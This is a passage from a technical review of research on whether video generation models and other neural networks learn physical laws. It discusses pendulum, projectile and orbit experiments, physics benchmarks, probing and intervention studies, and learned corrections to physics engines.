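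The models also did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. For this test, Kang and colleagues used the engine behind the PHYRE puzzles. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object. The researchers kept 10 of the 70 possible combinations out of training. Ten people then judged whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics.

| Combinations in training | Judged wrong, familiar combinations | Judged wrong, new combinations |
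|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

A smaller model trained on all 60 combinations failed on 24% of the new ones. Kang and colleagues conclude that builders should add variety to the training data rather than just volume. This is plausible, because volume alone didn't improve predictions at new speeds, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of variety and volume. Each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the set with ten times the variety was also ten times as large. The judges also relied on first impressions, so they could have missed a ball that bounced slightly too fast.

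### Signs of copying

Kang and colleagues suspected that their models were imitating the nearest training example. To check, they trained a model on balls moving to the right at speeds between 2.5 and 4, then gave it slower balls, which it tended to speed up. They trained another model on the same videos plus mirror images, so that balls moved both ways. This model sometimes made a slow ball moving right reverse direction just after the opening frames. That breaks the laws of motion, but it makes sense if the model had matched the slow ball to a clip of one moving left.

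They also created conflicts between features. When a model trained on red balls and blue squares received the opening frames of a blue ball, it generated a video in which the ball turned into a blue square. In all 1,400 tests of colour against shape, the model kept the colour and changed the shape. Tests of other pairs showed that models preserved colour most strongly, followed by size, speed and shape. The researchers suggest that a model preserves the feature whose change would alter the most pixels. In support, when they replaced the square with a ring, so that changing the shape also meant altering many pixels, the model sometimes changed the colour instead. Ranking colour above speed is bad for predicting motion, because a ball's path depends on its speed, not its colour.

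Kang and colleagues also gave some models the balls' initial state as numbers, and others a written description of it. Neither improved predictions inside the training range. Outside it, the numbers made the errors slightly larger and the text made them much larger. The models had enough information about the starting state but lacked a rule that still worked at new speeds.

The experiments in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* support a narrower conclusion than the one on its project page, which says that video generation "fails to learn physical laws from video data, even with scaling". The models were diffusion transformers with 22 million to 456 million parameters, while current open models have billions, and they were trained from scratch on a few kinds of artificial two-dimensional scene. The speed tests scaled up the data only by adding videos from the same range of speeds,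 so they did not measure the effect of widening that range.

Kang and colleagues tried one model that already had broad training on internet video, Stable Video Diffusion. After further training on the constant-speed videos, its error was 0.05 inside the training range and 0.91 outside it, both higher than for a model trained from scratch. They attributed this to the difference between internet video and plain moving discs. Newer, larger models have done better on a different problem.

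### A lamp in an earthquake

In November 2026, Li and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology tested whether video models could learn how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. The lamp obeys a pendulum equation:

θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ

θ is the lamp's angle from the vertical, θ′ and θ″ are its angular velocity and acceleration, and u″ is the sideways acceleration of the ceiling. L is the lamp's effective length, ω² is g/L, and ζ is the damping, which is small (0.005). The sin θ term represents gravity pulling the lamp back, and the right-hand side represents the push from the ceiling.

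They solved this equation to make 5,206 training videos, each 12 seconds long, from 91 earthquake records and 15 simulated buildings. The lamps came in eight shapes and five lengths, from 0.81 to 1.51 metres. Each video showed one lamp centred on a black background.

They then adapted six existing video generators by keeping the original weights fixed and training small additions to them, using flow matching and no loss term for physics. Each model received the first frame and the motion of the ceiling, as both video and numbers. It generated the full video as a rollout, two seconds at a time, continuing each time from the last two seconds of its own output.

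On 400 unseen cases, the best model, Wan 2.2, placed the lamp with a horizontal error of 18.7 millimetres, less than the width of one pixel. But a low error doesn't show that a model follows the pendulum equation, because most swings in an earthquake are small, and for small swings a simpler equation gives nearly the same answer. Li and colleagues therefore designed three tiers of tests, each requiring more of the physics than the one before.

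The first tier is resonance. For small angles, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and the simplified equation predicts that the lamp swings most when the ceiling shakes at the lamp's natural frequency and stays nearly still when the ceiling shakes much faster.

Second, a lamp on a rigid rod moves in an arc, so it has to rise as it swings out. Its height above its lowest point is D − √(D² − x²), where D is its distance from the pivot and x is its sideways displacement. If D is 1 metre, a lamp 30 centimetres to one side should be 4.6 centimetres above its lowest point. The models did not receive this height as an input.

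The third tier is *softening*. As θ grows, sin θ falls behind it, so gravity pulls a wide swing back more weakly than the simplified equation predicts and the swing takes longer. If T₀ is the time for a very small swing and θ₀ the largest angle in radians, the time for a full swing is

T = T₀(1 + θ₀²/16 + smaller terms)

A 1-metre pendulum takes 2.01 seconds to swing out and back when released from 10 degrees, and 2.15 seconds from 60 degrees. To test whether the model reproduced this difference, the researchers released the lamp from different angles without shaking it, so that nothing in the input set the rhythm. The model received either two seconds of a correct swing ending at the release position or a single still frame.

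| Model | Horizontal error | Resonance | Arc | Softening, after two seconds of video | Softening, from one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 18.7 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | In three of four runs |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 22.3 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helios | 24.3 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 24.9 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kandinsky WM 1.0 | 25.7 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
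| SANA-Video 2.0 | 62.0 mm | Yes | No | No | No |

The softening result is the most surprising, because the effect barely appears in the training videos. The nonlinear correction made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement, so a network could have left it out with almost no increase in prediction error. Most of that 0.74% came from the 1% of two-second windows in which the lamp swung beyond 45 degrees.

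To test whether the models were just continuing the rhythm of the clip, Li and colleagues replaced it with one of an imaginary pendulum that doesn't soften, ending in exactly the same frame. Most of the softening remained, so the models must have set the rhythm mainly from the lamp's position and speed at the moment of release.

They also altered the earthquakes in 24 unseen cases, halving, switching or stopping the shaking six seconds into the video to produce 63 edited versions. Each edited version shared its first half with the original, and the edits were unlike any training record, so replaying a training video wouldn't give the right difference between the two. A model passed if its error was less than half the size of the true change. Wan passed in 60 of the 63 versions, SANA in 27, and the other four models in 53 to 63 each. These results are strong evidence that the shaking drove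 the motion, and they are much harder to explain as copying than a good average score would be.

### The right law with the wrong starting state

HunyuanVideo failed in the strangest way. Given a still frame of the lamp being released from 60 degrees, it showed the lamp hanging motionless in the air. The lamp did swing when the researchers instead supplied two seconds of video ending in the same pose, and wider swings took longer, as they should.

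A pendulum's future motion depends on its position and velocity, but a still frame shows only its position. The model has to infer that the lamp is at rest, at an angle where no lamp in the training data rested. All six models nearly always inferred this correctly at 10 and 20 degrees, close to the usual resting position. At wider angles, most of them failed, and three produced swings that mostly grew wider, which is impossible for a lamp that nothing is pushing.

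Li and colleagues conclude that a model may generate a wrong video because it inferred the wrong state of the scene, not because it failed to learn a physical law. An odd-looking video is therefore not proof that a model has learned no physics. A physics engine can fail in the same way, as ADEPT did when its vision network put an object in the wrong place. But for someone who has only a photograph and needs to know what will happen next, either error can make the prediction wrong.

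The models received the lamp's length as a number, but they could also estimate it from the picture. When the researchers supplied a wrong number, Wan's horizontal error was 38 to 39 millimetres. The pendulum equation's error rose from 11.5 millimetres with the right length to between 175 and 214 with the wrong one. Wan did better because it took the length almost entirely from the picture, which a physics engine with a good vision system could also do. For the same reason, a user can't make Wan's lamp longer by typing in a larger number.

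### How far outside the training data

Some lamps were longer or shorter than any in training, at 1.76 and 0.70 metres. If the models had copied the nearest example, these lamps would have swung as if they had the nearest training length, which was 14% to 17% off. Wan's typical error was at most 6.3%, and three other models also extended beyond the training lengths in nearly every test. This contradicts Kang and colleagues' finding that models copy the nearest example, at least for these models and this task.

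However, Li and colleagues' test went less far beyond the training data than Kang and colleagues' did. A pendulum's period depends on the square root of its length, so the new lamps' natural periods were only 7% to 8% outside the training range, whereas Kang and colleagues tested balls up to 50% faster than any in training. The training videos also included a few of the wide swings used to test softening, and Li and colleagues never changed gravity.

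The more impressive tests used scenes that differed from the adaptation videos, which had each contained only one object. When the researchers hung two or three objects of different lengths from the same ceiling, each swung at a different rate. Wan also animated a lamp in a real photograph, and the timing of the swing implied a length of 1.44 to 1.63 metres, compared with 1.41 to 1.57 metres from the photograph's geometry.

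These abilities seem to come from the models' earlier training on general video. Li and colleagues trained two networks from scratch on the lamp videos alone. On familiar kinds of test, both had about half Wan's error, and they learned softening when given two seconds of video. But when they started from a still frame and the lamp was released from a wide angle, they couldn't keep its shape. They also merged three objects into one in the centre of the picture. So a few thousand narrow videos were enough to teach the pendulum's motion, and broad training let models apply it to new scenes.

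Broad training alone wasn't enough. Before adaptation, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, and most couldn't preserve the object's shape. The test may slightly understate their ability, because they hadn't yet been trained to use the numbers describing the ceiling's motion, and a lamp on a black background is unusual footage. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a general video model can already apply the law of pendulum motion. A robot would need a set of videos comparable to those 5,206 for each new mechanism, unless adaptation to one mechanism carried over to others, which this study didn't test.

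The narrow training data also caused errors. When the researchers moved the support 75 centimetres to one side, four of the six models placed the lamp too close to the centre, where every training lamp had been. After adaptation, most of HunyuanVideo's ordinary videos, which had previously shown motion, were still.

Li and colleagues extended the work by training one version of Wan on the lamp, a double pendulum and a block that rocks on the floor. It learned the double pendulum's resonance and softening, and it correctly learned when the block lifts. But the block should lose some of its speed when it hits the floor, and in the generated videos it lost only 31% of the right amount. The autoencoder had kept this information, so the error came from the predictor. The researchers suggest that brief events such as impacts are harder to learn than softening, which affects every swing. A physics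 engine handles an impact with a single formula, so this is an important weakness in a model meant to replace an engine.

The number of new frames kept from each window also affected a rollout, somewhat as the time step affects a physics engine's simulation. The model normally kept all 48 new frames before starting the next window. When it kept fewer, the lamp in Wan's video lost energy up to twice as fast, although the physical scene was the same.

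### Forty experiments on eight models

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) covered many mechanisms besides the pendulum, with 40 tasks in nine areas of physics. Each task consists of an opening picture and a text prompt. One, for example, starts with two pendulums of different lengths about to swing. Eight models generated four videos per task, with no special training from the researchers.

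One way to grade such videos is to compare them with a recording of the real event. This works when the event can unfold in only one way, but a video with slightly different timing can lose points even if it obeys every physical law. Another way is to ask an AI model whether the video looks right. This works for almost any scene, but the grade depends on how well that model understands physics. Gao and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in videos, but only 64.6% of questions about the physics.

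*Last Exam* instead measures quantities that a law relates to each other. Suppose a ball leaves the ground at 45 degrees with speed v. It should reach a height H of v²/4g and land at a distance R of v²/g, so H/R should be exactly one quarter. The speed and gravity cancel, which means that a program can measure both lengths in pixels without knowing the scale of the picture. If e is the error in the ratio, the score for this measurement is

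s = 1/(1 + |e|/0.1)

A ball with an H/R of 0.35 would therefore score 0.5. One drawback is that gravity cancels out of the ratio, so a ball thrown under the moon's gravity would get a full score.

An AI model first checks that the required objects and events are visible and consistent. This check counts for 15% of the final score and the physical measurements count for 85%, but a video that fails the check scores zero for physics. To test the measurements, the researchers applied them to simple animations that follow the laws, which averaged 97.5 out of 100 for physics.

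ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 scored highest, at 57.76 out of 100. MiniMax H3 scored 54.89, Cosmos 3 Super 42.46, VBVR-Wan2.2 37.79, Wan 2.2 35.66, LingBot-Video 32.25, HunyuanVideo 1.5 31.97 and CogVideoX 1.5 18.81. Averaging the task scores within each area gives:

| Area | All eight models | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling, throwing and collisions | 28 | 46 | 47 |
| Rolling, friction and balance | 40 | 50 | 58 |
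| Pendulums | 50 | 72 | 67 |
| Light and shadows | 40 | 64 | 55 |
| Liquid levels and floating | 68 | 74 | 85 |
| Freezing and melting | 20 | 62 | 26 |
| Electricity and magnetism | 32 | 48 | 49 |
| Sand and draining liquids | 51 | 69 | 58 |
| Surface tension and thick liquids | 45 | 55 | 66 |

Generated videos of free fall can look right but get the physics wrong. An object falling from rest should cover distances in the ratio 1:3:5 over successive equal time intervals. Every free-fall video passed the visual check, but the average score was only 26.6. Videos of equal-mass collisions averaged 15.2, about what a video would score for looking consistent with no correct physics. When ice containing a stone melts in a glass, the water level should fall, but none of the eight models earned any points for the physics in this test.

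Comparisons between areas are rough, because some tasks are much easier to score well on. Water expands by about 9% when it freezes, but a video in which it didn't expand at all would still get about 96 for physics. The high scores for connected vessels are also weak evidence, since two liquid levels that differ by a tenth of the picture's height still get 0.91 on the main measurement. Scores can also be too low, because a video gets zero if the program can't extract a required measurement, even if the motion was correct.

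Gao and colleagues also compared their measurements with human ratings. When two videos of the same task were ranked, with ties allowed, the measurements matched a human rater's ranking 51.6% of the time. An AI judge matched it 43.4% of the time, and a second person 56.6%. Moderate agreement isn't a serious problem for the measurements, because people are an imperfect standard for physics, as the experiments with block towers showed.

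Other video models might beat the best score. Wang, Chen and colleagues name Sora, Veo, Kling, Wan and Gen-3 as leading models, but of the five, Gao and colleagues tested only Wan. Rankings can also depend on the benchmark. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports scores on Physics-IQ Verified, which compares generated videos with recordings of real experiments. Cosmos 3 Super leads MiniMax H3 on that benchmark by 42.7 to 39.8, the reverse of their order in *Last Exam*. Part of the reason may be that Cosmos received longer prompts, which raised the score of the smaller Cosmos 3 Nano from 30.2 to 37.3. A difference of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one model follows physical laws better than another.

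### More video or a different objective

When OpenAI introduced Sora in 2024, it called scaling up video models a promising route to general simulators of the physical world. The evidence supports a narrower version of that claim. Models trained on more varied data make fewer errors on new combinations, and pretraining on general video let the lamp's motion transfer to new scenes. The two best scores in *Last Exam*, three times the lowest, came from models with no special physics training for the test.

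Training on a hundred times as many clips of the same kind didn't teach Kang and colleagues' models how a ball moves at speeds outside the training range, although filling gaps within that range did help. Broader data works partly by bringing more cases inside the range. That could be enough for kitchens, where most speeds and materials are familiar, but it doesn't mean the model has learned a law that holds at any speed. In *Towards World Simulator*, Meng and colleagues (2025) likewise found that larger models and better prompts weren't enough to solve their benchmark of physical common sense, especially for scenes with a lot of motion.

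The softening result makes it hard to argue that prediction can never yield a law. Five models learned a small nonlinear effect from a loss that had no term for it, and so did two networks trained only on the lamp videos. But training on prediction doesn't guarantee a correct law, because the loss rewards one only where there are training videos. A network can fit those videos perfectly and still be wrong elsewhere.

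Changing what the network has to predict may help as much as adding video. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* describes a video generator with separate slots for a forecast of how the scene will develop. A network trained to predict learned summaries of frames supplies the forecast, and an extra loss trains the slots to match the summary of what happened. With these slots and further training, Cosmos 3 Nano's Physics-IQ Verified score rose from 37.3 to 43.6, slightly above the 42.7 of a model four times its size. The extra training videos could account for some of this gain. However, ordinary training on the same videos left the score of a smaller version of Wan almost unchanged. The version with slots gained 1.5 points, but that is roughly the size of the random variation between runs.

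The paper's largest gain, 9.9 points over ordinary training, was on a test that showed the same experiments from new camera angles, so it is weak evidence about unfamiliar physics. The slots contain no equations, and they are trained with another prediction loss, which also guarantees nothing outside the training data.

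## Looking for physical quantities inside trained networks

A generated video of a swinging lamp doesn't show how the network produced it. The network could track the lamp's position and speed and apply one rule to both, as a physics engine does, or it could combine many narrow rules that give the same results in familiar cases. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by measuring how networks respond to impossible events, reading quantities from their internal activity, and changing that activity to observe the effects.

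### Surprise at impossible events

ADEPT and PLATO were given surprise tests, but their designers had built in representations of objects. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of test to V-JEPA, a Meta video model without built-in object representations, in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*.

V-JEPA consists of an *encoder*, which turns patches of video into lists of numbers that summarise them, and a *predictor*. During training, a program hides part of the video, and the predictor estimates the encoder's numbers for the hidden part from the rest. Because the predictor doesn't have to reproduce the missing pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the flicker of leaves. However, it would always be right if the encoder gave every video the same numbers. To discourage that, the program takes the predictor's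 targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder and never adjusts the copy to reduce the error.

To test the trained model, the researchers let it predict the numbers z for upcoming frames and compared them with the numbers the encoder produced from the real frames:

surprise(t) = ‖ẑ(t) − z(t)‖

Each test paired a possible video with an impossible one, such as one in which a ball rolls behind a screen and never reappears. V-JEPA passed if its surprise was higher for the impossible video. Random guessing would again score 50%.

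V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys (a set of simple computer-generated scenes), 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than networks with random weights, as did Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answer questions about videos in words. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video beat chance on IntPhys.

The random networks are a useful check because some test videos contain simple visual differences that give away the answer. On GRASP's videos about whether objects have support, random networks averaged 58%, while a smaller version of V-JEPA averaged 98%. It showed no significant gain over random networks on GRASP's tests of collision, solidity and colour, or on InfLevel's tests of gravity and solidity. V-JEPA seems to have learned much more about objects continuing to exist than about how they affect each other, including in collisions,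 which a useful physics engine must handle.

A harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), soon followed, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Its videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball either rolls straight down a path or changes course, and the path is either clear or blocked by a brick. Each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a network can't pass by treating one kind of movement as odd.

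| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned summaries | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned summaries | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | An autoencoder's latents | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | | | 96.4% |

These scores probably overstate the models' ability, because Bordes and colleagues tested most of them with about a dozen settings and reported the best result. The Cosmos score on the original test also weakens the idea that a network must predict learned summaries to do well, since Cosmos predicts the latents of an ordinary autoencoder instead.

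The drop on IntPhys 2 is strong evidence that V-JEPA's 98% didn't reflect a general grasp of even these basic principles, but it doesn't show which part failed. A network might have learned that balls can't pass through bricks but stop representing the brick when the camera turns away, or fail to recognise it in shadow.

### Reading a quantity with a probe

A surprise score shows that a vanished ball affects a network's predictions, but not which quantities the network keeps track of. To look for a particular quantity, researchers freeze the network, run videos with known answers through it, and record the activity h, a long list of numbers, at one layer. They then fit a probe, usually a very simple one:

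ŷ = w·h + b

Here ŷ is the probe's estimate of, say, the ball's speed, and w and b are fitted to the known answers. Researchers then test the probe on new videos and usually report R², which is 1 if every estimate is exact and 0 if the probe does no better than always giving the average.

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2. On synthetic videos of a single ball, probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through the network. At about the same depth in V-JEPA 2, the accuracy of probes trained to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos rose from near chance to 85–95%. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output.

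A typical physics engine stores velocity as horizontal and vertical components, whereas these networks seem to separate speed from direction. Acceleration was also readable as early as velocity, so the networks apparently don't calculate it from changes in a stored velocity.

Video generators are harder to probe, because they start from noise and have no internal activity that corresponds to a given real video. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, got around this by running the generator backwards. They compressed a real video into its latent z and then, over 100 steps, undid the changes that the generator would have made:

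z(earlier) = z(later) − v(later)Δt

Here v is the network's output, the direction in which it would move the latent to turn noise into video. This process produced a block of noise that regenerates nearly the same video, along with a record of the network's activity at each step.

Probes trained to classify each video as possible or impossible were right 81.27% of the time for the smallest version of Wan and 71.36% for V-JEPA 2, averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel and over all of each network's layers. The best single layer of Wan reached 88.9%. Probes fitted to the compressed video alone scored 50%, so the generator itself must have put the information into a readable form. These figures aren't comparable with V-JEPA's 98%, because here a probe trained on labelled examples classified each video without its partner for comparison.

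Esmati and colleagues conclude that video generators contain physical information even when their own videos break the corresponding laws. The evidence supports this, but the gap may be less surprising than it sounds. They ran the probe on finished videos, in which the ball had already vanished, and detecting a mistake is easier than working out where the ball should go. The same caution applies to their finding that probes could read a thrown ball's initial speed, with an R² of at least 0.88, because those videos showed the throw.

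The result also depends on how the researchers recovered the activity. With 20 backward steps instead of 100, the noise still regenerated a faithful video, but probe accuracy for Wan fell from 82% to 57%. On IntPhys 2, the probes scored only about 55% to 68% for all the generators and encoders.

### A readable state with the wrong dynamics

A probe can recover the state perfectly from a system whose dynamics are useless for planning. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, showed this with a planner that swings a pole upright on a moving cart. They gave it the exact state and the true simulator, then added noise to the simulator's predictions. The more noise they added, the worse the planner did, but the probe's R² stayed at 1.

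They call a model *faithful* if the state can be recovered from its encoding and two calculations always agree. In one, the agent pushes the cart and encodes what it then observes. In the other, it encodes what it observes before the push and uses its learned dynamics to predict the result. In symbols, the second condition is

F̂(E(o(t)), a(t)) = E(o(t+1))

where o(t) is the observation, E is the encoder and F̂ is the learned transition function.

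Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three systems that learn such models, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on a pendulum, the cart and a jointed arm. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their rollouts went wrong within a few steps. Besides dynamics, TD-MPC2 learns which situations are promising and which actions usually work. When the researchers removed this extra knowledge and planned with the learned dynamics alone, versions trained on pixels earned much less reward on the pendulum and cart. Versions with accurate dynamics, mostly those that received the true state, did as well as before.

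This result qualifies the theorem by Richens and colleagues. A capable agent's information about its environment may be outside the part that engineers call the world model. The agent can succeed because its policy makes up for bad predictions.

### Changing the activity

A causal edit tests whether a network uses a physical quantity. Researchers change part of the network's activity while it processes a video, let the later layers run as usual, and check whether the output changes to match. For example, if a network uses a stored direction of motion to predict an object's path, rotating that direction by 90 degrees should rotate the predicted path by 90 degrees.

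In the layers where direction becomes readable, Joseph and colleagues first stopped the network from combining information from patches close together in space, time or both. They also measured how well it recognised objects in ordinary photographs, to check that they hadn't broken the network as a whole.

| Connections blocked | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible? | Objects in photographs |
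|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Nearby in both, over shorter distances | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The edits damaged both physical tasks much more than object recognition, so these connections matter for motion. Blocking connections across time reduced accuracy at judging impossible events to near chance but left direction mostly readable. The last edit made direction nearly unreadable, but accuracy at judging events stayed above chance. The network therefore seems unlikely to judge events using the direction that the probe reads.

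They also tried to set the direction to a chosen value. A physics engine stores direction in a couple of numbers. In V-JEPA 2, changing the activity along one of the probe's axes left an average error of more than 80 degrees, and the error fell below half a degree only when they changed dozens of axes together. This shows that direction is spread across many numbers, but it's weak evidence that the network uses those numbers to predict anything, because they measured the error from the probes' output after the change, not from a predicted path. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) builds on this work by intervening on VideoMAE's activity while the model runs.

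In video generators, the most readable layers aren't the most influential. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time and used their probes to judge how implausible the video became. Wan's most readable layer was layer 22 of 30, but noise did the most damage in the first nine, especially around layers 3 to 5. Esmati and colleagues suggest that physical structure forms early and only becomes easy to read later. That's possible, but an error in an early layer also passes through more of the network, so it could do more damage whatever that layer does.

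Cosmos 3 Super is a clearer case of a model that has information but doesn't use it. It answers questions in text and generates video, using two networks that exchange information. In *One Model, Two Physical Stories*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) gave both networks the same scenes, with numerical values for friction, bounciness and other properties. All 22 text answers were right. In the videos, a cube on a ramp stayed still all 48 times, although it should have slid in 24 of them. A dropped ball rebounded to about the right height in 1 of 24 videos.

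### Orbits without Newton's law

Probes and edits both require researchers to guess how a network might store a quantity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with an *inductive bias probe*, which has a trained network learn a small new task and checks what it predicts for cases it wasn't shown. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method never examines the network's internal activity.

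Their simplest example is a counter that moves left or right along a row of five squares. "Right, right" and "right, right, right, left" end on the same square, so they lead to the same state. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random, train the network on a few labelled sequences, and have it predict the labels of others. They repeat this with many random labellings. A network that tracks the square should predict the same label for two sequences that end on the same square, and often different labels for two that don't.

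A transformer trained to predict moves always chose legal ones, but it scored only 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling different squares apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same measures.

Vafa and colleagues then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted each planet's next position from the earlier ones, with an R² above 0.9999 on new systems. The state of a solar system here consists of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses of its bodies. The researchers made up 100 simple quantities that depend on this state and trained the network briefly on each. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

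They also tried a quantity from Newton's theory, the gravitational force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between the two bodies. The network received 1% of the true forces for our solar system and predicted the rest badly. The researchers then trained it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 other systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. For five different samples of systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. A comparison network that received the true state led to the correct law every time.

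The masses may explain part of this failure. When a sun is much heavier than its planet, the planet's mass barely affects its path, so a network given only positions has little information about that mass. But positions do reveal distance, and three of the five formulas didn't include it. The claim that the network applies a different law to each sample is less certain, because a formula search always returns a formula, even when the network's answers follow no law.

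### Training choices that change the result

Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own arbitrary starting code, so neighbouring bins were at first as unrelated as distant ones. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the trained network and found that it had only partly learned which bins were close together. A network without an accurate map of positions can't calculate distance, or the force that depends on it.

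They trained new transformers on plain coordinates instead of bins. At first, small errors in rollouts made the simulated planets fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Adding noise to the training inputs fixed this, as it had for learned simulators. They then varied how many past positions the network could see.

| Past positions available | Force (probe R²) | Shape of the ellipse (probe R²) |
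|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

With only two positions, the next one is approximately

r(t+Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) + aΔt²

where r is the planet's position and a its acceleration. The first two terms simply continue the planet's motion, so the network has to supply the acceleration, which comes from the force. In the units Liu and colleagues used, that adds a correction of about 0.04 per step for a planet at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 2. With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse to the past and continue along it, as Kepler did before Newton explained why planets move in ellipses.

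This is good evidence that the 2025 failure came partly from training choices and isn't a general limit of transformers. However, Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't repeat the test with new tasks. They also used a single sun of fixed strength, so their network never had to learn how force depends on mass. And the version with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately. If a network gets a lower error by fitting ellipses, training it for accuracy alone won't lead it to Newton's law.

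Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, adapted their networks to predict forces, giving each one 25 known force values per orbit. They scored direction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. An ordinary transformer averaged 0.337. Another version measured positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own internal activity would change as a planet moved. It averaged 0.544, the cosine of a 57-degree error. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further training, this version still led, 0.413 to 0.271. These results come from one training run of each network, and the predicted forces were still far from correct.

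A model that predicts positions more accurately doesn't necessarily learn forces more accurately. Christou and colleagues trained another version of their model to estimate angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five runs, this cut the average squared error in predicted positions from 0.86 to 0.14 squared astronomical units, but had mixed effects on how well the model learned forces.

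### One engine or many rules

A model that fits ellipses and a model that calculates forces predict the same path for an undisturbed planet. If a passing star suddenly shoves the planet, the force model needs only the latest positions to predict the new orbit, while the ellipse model is still using points from the old one. Changing conditions partway through is therefore a better way to distinguish the two than making the rollout longer. The lamp videos passed such a test when Li and colleagues altered the earthquake after six seconds. But that test covered a single mechanism, and a model that had learned a good rule only for lamps would also pass.

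A general engine would use the same stored quantities for many tasks. Joseph and colleagues looked for this by comparing the activity patterns that probes use to read direction with those that separate possible from impossible events. They found an overlap of only 7% to 13%, and interpret this as evidence against an engine. I'd expect little overlap in an engine like ADEPT too, since it stores an object's velocity separately from its surprise score but uses the velocity to calculate the score. Their edits could also damage one ability without damaging the other, which is better evidence of separate rules.

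Vafa and colleagues found a more direct sign of local rules in a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they trained it further to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, yet the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network had kept the information needed for its original task but lost information that other tasks would require. A physical equivalent would be a network that tracks a mug well enough to predict its slide but not how hard it would hit a glass.

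To show that a network has a general engine, researchers would need to change one quantity inside it, such as the mug's speed. The predicted slide, the force of the impact and the judgement about the glass would all have to change by the right amounts, including at speeds outside the training range. High scores on each task can't show this, because the network could be using a separate rule for each one. The network that Liu and colleagues limited to two positions comes closest to having one law inside it, but they tested it on only one kind of motion, around one sun.

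## Physics engines extended by learned corrections and by generated code

Rather than search a network for an engine, engineers can start with an engine and train a network to correct its mistakes. The network is then a residual model, and the system adds its output to the engine's:

x(t+1) = engine(x(t), a(t)) + correction(x(t), a(t))

Suppose mugs slow down faster than the engine predicts on one worn patch of a table. The network only has to learn the small extra loss of speed there, and its correction can stay near zero elsewhere. Without the engine, it would have to learn the whole slide from the same recordings.

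### What a correction adds

Ajay, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Augmenting Physical Simulators with Stochastic Neural Networks*, tested a learned correction to a physics engine on recordings of a real robot pushing a square block across a table. The engine used one friction value for the whole surface, although real friction varies from place to place. In *Combining Physical Simulators and Object-Based Networks for Control* (Ajay, Bauza and colleagues, 2019), the robot had the harder task of pushing one disc against another so that the second reached a target. The correction came from an interaction network, which can handle different numbers of objects.

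*TossingBot* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2019) corrected an action instead of a predicted state. The robot picked objects out of a bin and threw them into boxes beyond its reach. A formula gave the release speed. For example, an object thrown at 45 degrees needs √(9.8 × 1.5) = 3.8 m/s to land 1.5 metres away at the same height. The formula ignores air resistance, which slows a ping-pong ball, and assumes that the robot holds each object at its centre of mass. A screwdriver held by the shaft swings forward and flies too far. A neural network used the object and the planned grip to determine how much speed to add or subtract.

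| Test with a real robot | Engine or formula alone | Network alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position error for a pushed block | 6.9 mm | 2.8 mm | 2.0 mm |
| Position error for the second disc | 6.4 mm | 2.1 mm | 1.5 mm |
| Throws that landed in the right box | 61.3% | 54.2% | 84.7% |
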